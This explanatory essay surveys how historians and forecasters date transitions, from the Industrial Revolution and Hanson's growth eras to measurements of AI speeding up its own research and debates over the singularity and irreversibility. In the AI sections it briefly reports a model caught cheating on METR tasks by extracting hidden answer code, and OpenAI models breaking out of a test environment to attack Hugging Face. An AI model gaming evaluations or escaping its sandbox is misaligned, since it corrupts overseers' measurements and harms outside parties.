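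The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the estimates downwards in the 1980s and early 1990s. Crafts argued that Deane and Cole had adjusted nineteenth-century incomes for inflation with an unsuitable price index, which made real growth look too fast. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues rebuilt the figures from the output of each sector and found that growth between 1800 and 1830 had been slightly slower still. The table compares the older growth accounts, based on Deane and Cole, with the latest ones. The rates are yearly averages, and some periods differ by a few years between the two sets.

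| Period | Output, older | Output, newer | Output per worker, older | Output per hour, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1830–1860 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the older figures, growth more than doubles around 1800 and then levels off. In the newer ones it rises step by step, and most of the improvement in productivity comes after 1830. Output per worker rose 47 per cent between 1800 and 1830 by the older estimates, while output per hour of work rose only 9 per cent by the newer ones.

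*The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* notes that estimates of the economy's size in the mid-nineteenth century have hardly changed. If growth up to then was slower, as the revision suggests, Britain must have been richer at the start than previously thought. The same source reports that in Crafts's estimates output per head grew by 0.31 per cent a year between 1700 and 1760, and 0.35 per cent between 1780 and 1801. At the second rate, output per head would take about two hundred years to double.

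These figures make a sudden start unlikely. In 1960 the American economist W. W. Rostow dated a British "take-off" to the two decades after 1783. Crafts finds a slow acceleration and no take-off. Deane and Cole had already found that investment rose gradually over some seventy years, with the clearest break coming with the railways.

New machines can't raise average growth much while they make up a tiny part of the economy, so growth could be slow despite such famous inventions. Steam is the best example. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) estimates that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1830. Water power was still cheaper for most users, and farming and most services hardly used steam at all. Crafts cites a calculation that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower if Watt had never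 improved the steam engine. Between 1830 and 1860, when companies built the railways, steam's contribution rose to 0.24 points a year.

A statistician of the time would have struggled to detect the change even with modern national accounts. Annual growth in total output rose by about 0.7 percentage points between the 1760s and the early nineteenth century. If good and bad harvests made yearly growth vary by 3 percentage points, a CUSUM test that allowed one false alarm a century would have taken about thirty years to confirm the rise, even with an adjusted threshold.

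The change was gradual but still large. Crafts finds that productivity grew almost half a percentage point a year faster between 1780 and 1860 than between 1700 and 1780. The textile, iron and transport industries alone contributed about that much growth, so he still regards the Industrial Revolution as a historical discontinuity caused by new technology. The revised figures undermine attempts to date its start to a particular decade, but not the claim that it took place.

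### Hanson's growth eras

Historians could also look for the break in world output over a much longer period. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output over the last two million years. Both treat history as a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate. In the first model, the old and new economies grow independently, and world output is their sum. A new era begins when its economy becomes the largest. In the second, the economies can help or replace each other.

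| Era | Doubling time, first model | Start | Doubling time, second model | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The models' dates for farming differ by no more than two centuries, and their dates for the start of industry differ by 117 years. The models fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, so the fit gives little reason to prefer one date to the other. Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the unnamed era in the first model. The era seems to be there only because, without it, a plain sum would make the transition to industry too abrupt.

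The second model does without the extra era by combining the old part x and the new part y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. If a is very large, the result is close to the larger part, so growth switches abruptly from the old rate to the new one. The closer a is to zero, the longer the transition takes. The best fit gave an a of 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming improved each other's methods.

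World growth in this model is a weighted average of the old rate and the new, industrial rate. With Hanson's figures, the weight of the industrial rate rises from a tenth to nine tenths between about 1800 and the 2230s. The year 2020 is only the midpoint of this period, and another dating rule could put the start of the industrial era centuries earlier or later. The transition is probably so long partly because world output combines countries that industrialised at very different times. The model also implies that the world economy has grown by more than 5 per cent a year since 2000. It actually grew by 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, so the date of 2020 deserves little confidence.

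Anyone who divides history in this way must choose how many eras to allow, how they combine and what counts as the start of one. The estimates for early periods are too poor to settle these choices. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* remarked that any curve fits such data if researchers don't specify what kind of errors they expect in it.

Hanson suggests how people might detect a new era early. It should begin as something small that steadily doubles faster than the economy, long before it affects total output. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. But Hanson adds that many things grow faster than the economy for a while, and that nearly all of them slow down when the economy's size limits them. An observer in 1800 could have counted journals, but would have needed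 some reason to expect them, rather than canals, to keep outgrowing the economy.

He also used the lengths of past eras, measured in doublings of world output, to estimate when the next one might begin. The first model gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which of the last three eras he based the estimate on. The second, which he preferred, gave 1976 or 1996. Three of these five dates have passed without a new era. Because the estimates rest on so few past transitions, they are weak evidence about whether or when another will come.

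### A singularity that ended in 1918

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi declared that the singularity had already happened, that we call it the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He found all the usual signs in that period. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses who tried to predict it failed. Human life changed in a profound and disorientating way, and old limits of space and time disappeared. People merged with machines. Vast inhuman systems for processing information appeared, in the form of markets and bureaucracies, and drew in more and more of the world.

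Shalizi called the idea that the singularity happened in the long nineteenth century a "semi-crank pet notion", but it is a useful test of definitions. That period meets most popular definitions of a singularity at least as well as many forecasts do. Some of the signs were also visible at the time, since Carlyle had described several by 1829.

The Industrial Revolution does not meet Vinge's definition, which requires a superhuman intelligence that improves itself faster and faster. Shalizi writes that the markets and bureaucracies he describes "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Even if large organisations count as superhuman, the nineteenth century lacks the acceleration. In Crafts's figures, British output grew by 2.4 per cent a year between 1856 and 1873 and 1.9 per cent a year between 1873 and 1913. If the process had been improving itself at ever shorter intervals,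 growth should have been speeding up by then.

Nobody in 1918 could have said that a singularity had just ended, because the word did not yet have this sense. Shalizi's claim is another case of a new concept changing how people describe an old event. Whether the description is right depends on which of Vinge's conditions one drops.

### The vote on the Anthropocene

Geologists have formal rules for dating epochs, and in 2024 they had to decide whether to recognise the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch in which human activity dominates the planet. When the chemist Paul Crutzen popularised the word in the early 2000s, he suggested that the epoch had begun in the late eighteenth century, around the time of Watt's steam engine. A working group later preferred a date within living memory, the early 1950s, when fallout from hydrogen bomb tests left plutonium in sediments worldwide.

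Geologists normally define an epoch formally by choosing a layer at one site to mark its start. Hunt reports in *Proposal to mark a new chapter in Earth's history rejected, scientists say* that the process took fifteen years and that the working group announced its choice, Crawford Lake in Ontario, in July 2023. The layer was in the top 10 to 15 centimetres of the lake's mud, according to IBB-CSIC (2024), a botanical institute in Barcelona. The proposal needed 60 per cent of the votes on an 18-member committee, but twelve members voted against it, four voted for it and two abstained. Officially, we still live in the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago.

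The members could accept that the plutonium was there and still reject it as the start of an epoch, because people had been clearing forests and farming for thousands of years before the bomb tests. Some geologists preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", a looser category that can begin at different times in different places. More measurements at Crawford Lake would not have resolved this disagreement.

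Eos reported that some scientists disputed whether the committee had followed its own rules, but the IUGS and ICS, the two international bodies responsible for the geological timescale, upheld the result. Both bodies expect scientists, politicians and the public to keep using the word, each with whatever starting date suits their purpose.

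## Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

Good's intelligence explosion has a specific cause: machines that help design better machines. People can therefore look for that cause directly, without waiting for its effects to appear in the output statistics or for historians to agree on a name. AI companies already use AI in their research, and several groups have tried to measure how much this speeds up the work and whether the gains lead to further gains.

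### The loop that would have to close

In recursive self-improvement, AI does research that produces better AI, which then does more research. In the summer of 2026, people still chose the goals of this research, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

A loop of this kind can also die out. Suppose that researchers improve AI by one unit, that this helps AI find a further k units, that those lead to k² more, and so on. If k is 0.5, the gains add up to 2 units, and if k is 0.9, they add up to 10. The total grows without limit only if k is at least 1, so that each gain leads to another at least as large. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, which pushes k down, while better AI pushes it up. If every round takes a year, growth is only exponential even with k above 1. For growth to reach infinity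 at a finite date, the rounds would also have to get shorter.

The work left to people limits how short they can get. Suppose AI does part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed:

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times the old speed |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed of research, and so does going from 98 to 99 per cent automation. Someone who tracked only the pace of research might therefore see little change until automation was nearly complete. Real research is less rigid, because AI can also help people with the remaining work, and a laboratory can rearrange its projects to need less of that work.

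### A test for runaway growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a way to test for a runaway loop with figures that companies already record. They write I for the capability of AI and consider growth of the form

dI/dt = a · I^p

This is the equation behind the doomsday formula, and p is Sandberg's φ, so as long as a stays constant, growth can run away only if p is above 1. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

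log(dI/dt) = log a + p · log I

An analyst can therefore plot the speed of improvement against capability, both on logarithmic scales, and read p from the slope:

p = d log(dI/dt) / d log I

If p is above 1, a 1 per cent rise in capability goes with a rise of more than 1 per cent in the speed of improvement, so the percentage growth rate is rising.

For example, suppose that a measure of capability doubles every eight months when it is 1, and every four months by the time it reaches 16. Its growth rate has doubled while the measure has doubled four times, so the growth rate is proportional to I^(1/4) and p is 1.25. If this continued, the measure would become infinite about 23 months after reaching 16.

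Jafari and colleagues calculate the limits set by a data centre's power supply, cooling and memory. No real quantity can keep p above 1 all the way to infinity, so an estimate above 1 is a warning about the current stretch of the curve. It does not identify the cause. If a company trebles its spending on computers, a rises and progress speeds up, which can push the measured slope above 1 even if AI does none of the research. Analysts have to subtract the effects of money, staff and equipment before they can attribute the acceleration to AI's feedback loop.

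### How the choice of scale can decide the result

People and dollars can be counted, but intelligence has no natural unit. Suppose an AI system takes the same exam every year and its score rises by 20 percentage points each time. One analyst measures capability by the score, and another by the number of right answers for each wrong one:

| Year | Score | Right answers per wrong answer | p on the second scale |
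|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite | |

On the first scale, the speed of improvement never changes, so p is zero throughout. On the second, p passes 1 halfway through the exam and a singularity arrives in year 5, but only because the system then answers every question correctly.

The value of p depends even on where the scale's zero is set. A quantity that doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, has a p of exactly 1. Adding 10 to every figure turns the 4 into 14 and raises p at that point to 3.5. Jafari and colleagues fix their scale with a set of benchmark tasks, but the exam contradicts their claim that rescaling the results of individual tasks leaves p unchanged. They also set capability to zero on a reference date, when its logarithm, and therefore p, is undefined.

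The test is informative only if a doubling of I corresponds to a meaningful change outside the index. The length of task that a machine can complete, measured in human working time, comes closer to meeting this condition than most scales. But a machine that could work indefinitely without losing track of its task would have an infinite score, and might still be no more intelligent than a graduate student.

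### What tests of AI models have found

Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids part of this problem by testing how well different curves predict data they were not fitted to. Its researchers fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to past values of four measures of AI capability. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; an index of mathematics tests; and the logarithm of METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of tasks AI can complete.

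Another Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on Epoch's index had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024, the date of change that best fitted the data. The data ran to December 2025. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024, five months after the estimated change. People invented this way of training models, so the acceleration is poor evidence that AI was improving itself. The change could also be a single step up to a faster but steady pace.

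METR measures an AI system's time horizon by giving it tasks that people have also done and rating each task by how long it took them. The horizon is usually the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon of the leading systems had been doubling every four months. A steady doubling time gives a p of 1, which is just short of runaway growth.

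By the spring of 2026, the best systems could do nearly every task in METR's collection, and METR called any time horizon measured above 16 hours unreliable. The test could not distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100, so it could not detect an acceleration among the most capable systems. METR (2026) found a second problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so analysts could have drawn different curves from the same test runs.

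*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from a new set of METR tasks. According to Newsroom America, some would take people far longer than any in the old set, and others require judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though some of their other abilities kept improving exponentially. Companies can train models most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but a researcher who picks a new direction may not know for a year whether she chose well. Scores on tasks with checkable answers may therefore overstate how close AI is to carrying out its own development.

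### What measurements inside the companies have found

The most detailed outside examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data on staff, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by the company's own version of Epoch's index.

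This estimate depends on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

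METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to what Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) describes as the increased use of AI in research and development. If so, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without the increased use of AI, instead of 1.9 times. AI therefore seems to be speeding up its own development at Anthropic, though mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

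One doubling of the pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because a good new tool could double the pace once and then leave it steady. In a self-sustaining loop, better models should speed up the work on their successors, so the pace should keep rising. METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, so it had little confidence in this conclusion.

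Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its best internal model estimated in polls that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR gave these polls very little weight, because respondents put little thought into their answers and because individual productivity gains do not speed up the company by the same amount. An engineer who writes programs twelve times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

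OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. If a team of sixty with agents is worth as much as a team of a hundred without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. The question was hypothetical and was asked at a different company, but this multiplier is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to twelve.

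Counting code can also overstate the speed-up. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, pointed out that research had not sped up eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. Using standard economic models, he still concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieved, though some of his colleagues disagreed. His result assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no longer for the same task. If AI needs three lines for what a programmer did in one, eight times as much code represents less than three times as much work.

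OpenAI also measured how often its agents finished research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Because success varies so much by type of task, the average is a poor guide to when agents will be able to do all of them without people.

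Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026 it estimated that this share had risen from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though its own models made the ratings. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected nearly full automation at the end of 2027. His projection assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first, which METR's results on judgement give some reason to doubt.

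Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. In METR's tests, the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks of at least sixteen hours, but OpenAI's agents failed on slightly more than half of the real tasks that took two to four hours. Naam also found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. He blames the messiness of real work. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Naam could say little about Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

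### Why outsiders may learn late

Anthropic's unreleased models show an acceleration that an outsider could reasonably have missed by looking only at the released ones. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the released models fit a single jump in the spring of 2026, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models rule this out. As Anthropic included newer models, its estimate of the acceleration rose from at least 1.5 times in September to about 1.7 times a few weeks later, and METR got 1.9 times when it added models that the public had never seen.

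METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by that date. The public therefore learned of a possible warning sixteen weeks after the date it applied to. This was partly a case of late recognition, because the evidence existed inside the company.

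People inside an AI company may also misread their own evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its staff survey too small, and the questions too coarse, to show much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

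Even outsiders who get access may not be free to report what they saw. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the public version of the November assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. His second reason is serious, since publishing the details could speed up the process that worries METR. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and McCandlish conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

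The companies' figures are also hard to compare. Nobody can convert a share of research "led" by Claude into a success rate on four-hour tasks at OpenAI, so if one rose while the other paused, readers could not tell which company was ahead. OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of self-improvement, but without common definitions, this requirement would produce more figures that are hard to compare.

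Sales figures don't depend on access to a laboratory, but they can mislead too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He pointed out that OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of revenue increased. If one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from 100 to 370, 1,810 and 12,430 over three years. It grows 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

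### The dispute over whether the singularity has begun

While researchers were arguing over a factor of two, some heads of AI companies declared that the singularity had started. Altman did so in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had been making the same claim since January. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Their critics disagree with them partly about the facts, but mostly about what the word means:

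| Who | What the definition requires | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: it has begun | A gradual takeoff, which can start while life seems normal | A long stall in progress, but he sets no deadline |
| Musk: it has begun | Machines that are superhuman "at many things" | Hardly anything, unless he says which things |
| Hassabis: it is near | An ascent that ends well above today's AI | The ascent failing to happen, again with no deadline |
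| Gary Marcus: not this decade | Technological growth that people can't control | A system that people try to shut down before 2030 and can't |
| Yann LeCun: no superintelligence yet | Competence in the physical world as well as in mathematics | Cars that drive themselves anywhere, and robots as able as a child |
| Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter: not yet | Machines that exceed human intelligence and keep improving themselves | An AI that produces better successors without human help |

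Altman's claim that the singularity is already here is hard to refute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that if the transformation can begin while people are still in control, any new ability can pass for a sign of it. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst interviewed for the article, proposed a stricter test, in which he would expect an AI in a singularity to set its own goals and keep itself going. The models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

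If Musk's definition means only that machines outperform people at many things, calculators and chess programs met it long ago. In November he made the stronger claim that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeros of a certain function lie. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, Musk didn't say which model he meant or give specific evidence. Even a correct proof would show exceptional ability in only one field, and Alpöge had worked on the proof too.

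LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car could yet drive itself under all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in twenty hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* quotes a reader's answer that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. The reader has a point about how fast people learn, but LeCun's example still refutes the claim that machines surpass people at everything. It would not refute a claim based on Good's definition, which covers only intellectual activities, unless driving is one of them.

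Riemer and Peter apply Vinge's definition in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argue that today's models can't improve themselves because their internal settings are fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, learned nothing from doing so. But the loop Good described only requires a machine to design a better one, not to alter itself. Their stronger argument is that people start every training run, which is consistent with METR's finding that AI works mainly as an assistant.

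They also argue that machines could not surpass human intelligence in general, because there is "no single ladder" on which to compare the two. If they are right, no evidence could show that their second condition had been met. A definition based on tasks avoids this difficulty, because a machine that beat the best people at every task would surpass them however the tasks were ranked.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, complains in The Week that none of the executives has defined what they mean. His own main test is human control, and he says people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off" but don't, mainly because of greed. A failed attempt to shut AI down could refute him, but people might lose that ability long before anyone tried. He also doubts that our descendants will pick out any single moment as the singularity.

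### Dates fixed by a rule in advance

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports doubts among outside evaluators about whether the model's test results show general intelligence. Even if those doubts are justified, historians could still choose that date, because a famous product launch is a convenient one to use.

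Forecasters can't rely on hindsight, so they decide in advance how to judge whether an event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks its panel of experts when most of them will agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100, and put the date at 2050 if they did.

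This rule produces a definite date for when experts accept that AGI exists. If a machine met the definition in 2040 but most of the panel remained unconvinced until 2043, the question would resolve to 2043. An impressive demonstration could also persuade them before any machine met the definition. The forecasts therefore predict both when a machine will meet the definition and how quickly experts will change their minds.

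The forecasting website Metaculus uses tests instead of votes for its question about "weakly general" AI. A single system must score well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play, and pass a conversation test of the kind required for the silver Loebner Prize, which was offered in a contest for programs that imitate human conversation. Nobody has to agree that the system is intelligent, so the date could be known on the day it passed the last test. But the Loebner contest was last held in 2019, so someone will have to judge what would have won the prize. A panel can adapt when a test goes out of date, but its members have to agree before there is a result.

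## What "irreversible" means and where the point of no return lies

Metaculus can identify the day a machine passes a set of tests, but its rule does not cover whether people could still go back afterwards. Many definitions of the singularity require that they couldn't. In 2005, Kurzweil described a period in which human life would be "irreversibly transformed". Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* long opened by describing technological growth that becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible", a phrase that Mucci (2024) repeated for IBM in *What is the technological singularity?* By March 2026, Wikipedia's editors had changed this to growth that "accelerates beyond human control".

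### Four claims in one word

Kurzweil applied the word to human life, while Wikipedia applied it to growth. A writer who calls technological growth irreversible could mean any of four things:

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the fact that it happened | Nothing |
| The stock of technology will not shrink | People lose or abandon much of what they have |
| Nobody can slow its growth | People slow it |
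| People can't regain control of its direction | People regain control |

The claim that the past cannot be undone is trivial, because it is true of every event. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) similarly notes in *Irreversibility* that all losses are irreversible in the sense that time moves on.

The claims about the stock of technology, its growth and its direction can each be true or false independently of the others. If every laboratory closed tomorrow, growth would slow, but people would keep the machines they already have. They might also lose control of where technology is heading and still be able to slow it down. A loss of control can also be temporary, so growth could be uncontrollable for a time without being irreversible.

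Mucci writes that technological evolution is "generally irreversible" and offers this as one reason to expect a singularity. The claim is most plausible if it means the stock of technology, since people seldom forget a useful invention. But a stock that never shrinks can still stop growing, so irreversibility in that sense gives little reason to expect a singularity.

The three claims about the future depend on everything anybody might try later, so people usually can't confirm them at the time. Physics sometimes gives people good reason to accept such a claim anyway. If the only copy of a manuscript burns, its readers can conclude right away that the text is gone, because nobody can reassemble it from the smoke. No known physical law prevents people from slowing technological growth or regaining control of it.

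### Impossible to undo and too costly to undo

Sunstein noted in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that many treaties and statutes single out irreversible harm for special caution, so environmental lawyers have had to ask what the word means. Four years later he still considered the idea "poorly defined". It might mean losing flexibility, when a decision closes off choices that people may want later, or losing something unique. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he also counts a loss as irreparable when people can do something about it but not enough.

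Suppose a mining company clears an ancient forest. It can replant the site and have trees again in thirty years, but an ancient forest would take centuries to return, and any beetle species that lived only there is gone forever. Whether the clearing was reversible depends on whether people want back the trees, the ancient forest or the beetle.

Whether a change is irreversible also depends on what people are prepared to pay to undo it. In another essay, Sunstein writes that climate change threatens to be irreversible "at least for all practical purposes", because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. People have added roughly 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air. Machines can extract it, but at 500 dollars a tonne, removing it all would cost about 550 trillion dollars, several times the world's annual economic output. Removing it all is therefore possible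 but too expensive. The cost may fall, because technological growth can make old changes cheaper to reverse.

Anyone who calls a change irreversible should also say who can't reverse it and within what time. A household can't remove a motorway, but a government can. An AI company can stop its own research but not its rivals', while governments acting together could stop more of it. If a change takes fifty years to reverse, historians may call it temporary, but it will be permanent for most people who are sixty when the change happens.

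### Why restoring the cause may not restore the state

Climate scientists often use a narrower meaning, which specifies both a method and a period. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in A Changing Climate*, describe parts of the climate, such as ice sheets, that can change state after a small increase in warming. These changes are often irreversible over several human generations, in the sense that the old state does not return when the temperature goes back to its old value. This property is called hysteresis, and one of the simplest equations that produces it is

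dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system and r is the outside pressure on it. The system is at rest when dx/dt is zero, which means that r equals x³ − x. The table shows where x comes to rest if somebody raises r slowly from −0.4 to 0.4 and then lowers it again:

| r | x while r is rising | x while r is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
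| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

As r rises, x rises slowly and then jumps. For negative x, x³ − x can't exceed 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Once r passes that value, the low resting state disappears and x moves to the high one. By symmetry, x returns to the low state only when r falls below about −0.385. Between those two values of r, x can rest in either state, and the present value of r alone isn't enough to tell which.

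Shallow lakes behave roughly this way. Fertiliser washes in from farms and feeds algae, which cloud the water until the plants on the bottom die. Without plants to hold it down, the mud stirs up easily and keeps the water cloudy. If farmers then reduce their fertiliser to its earlier level, the lake may stay cloudy until they reduce it much further.

In the equation, going back requires lowering r by about 0.77 from the level that caused the jump. If nobody can lower it that far, the change is irreversible by that route. Farmers, for example, can't cut fertiliser use below zero. But people may be able to change x directly. Lake managers sometimes remove fish that stir up the mud, which can clear the water enough for plants to grow back. Hysteresis therefore makes a change harder to reverse, but only in some cases impossible.

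### The delay after a threshold

A system that crosses such a threshold doesn't necessarily change much at first. Close to the point where a resting state disappears, systems of this kind approximately follow the equation

dx/dt = μ + x²

where μ (mu) measures how far the pressure exceeds the threshold. If μ is −1, for example, x can rest at −1, and it returns there after any disturbance that leaves it below 1. Above 1 it runs away. If μ is positive, x has nowhere to rest and always rises, most slowly when x is zero. The passage from far below zero to far above it takes

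∫ dx/(μ + x²) = π/√μ

The passage takes about 31 time units if μ is 0.01 and 314 if μ is 0.0001, so an excess a hundred times smaller makes the passage ten times longer.

Suppose that x is at rest at −1 when μ suddenly rises from −1 to 0.01:

| Time since the threshold | x |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.15 |
| 10 | −0.05 |
| 15 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.17 |
| 28 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 2.4 |

Between times 5 and 25, x rises by only about 0.3. It then becomes infinite in less than six time units, though a real system would settle into some new state. The change remains reversible throughout the slow stretch and for some time after it, until x reaches 1 at time 29.4. If μ goes back to −1 before then, x returns to its old resting place.

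No one has shown that societies obey either of these equations. There is no agreement on what x or μ would represent in a society, and people can see a threshold coming and change their behaviour. The equations show only that a system can cross a threshold long before it changes visibly, and that crossing it can be reversible.

### Overshooting climate thresholds

Ritchie and colleagues applied the same theory to simple climate models. In one illustration, global warming rises steadily and passes a 2°C threshold after fifty years. A fast system changes almost at once, while a slow system with the same threshold doesn't finish changing until about year 100.

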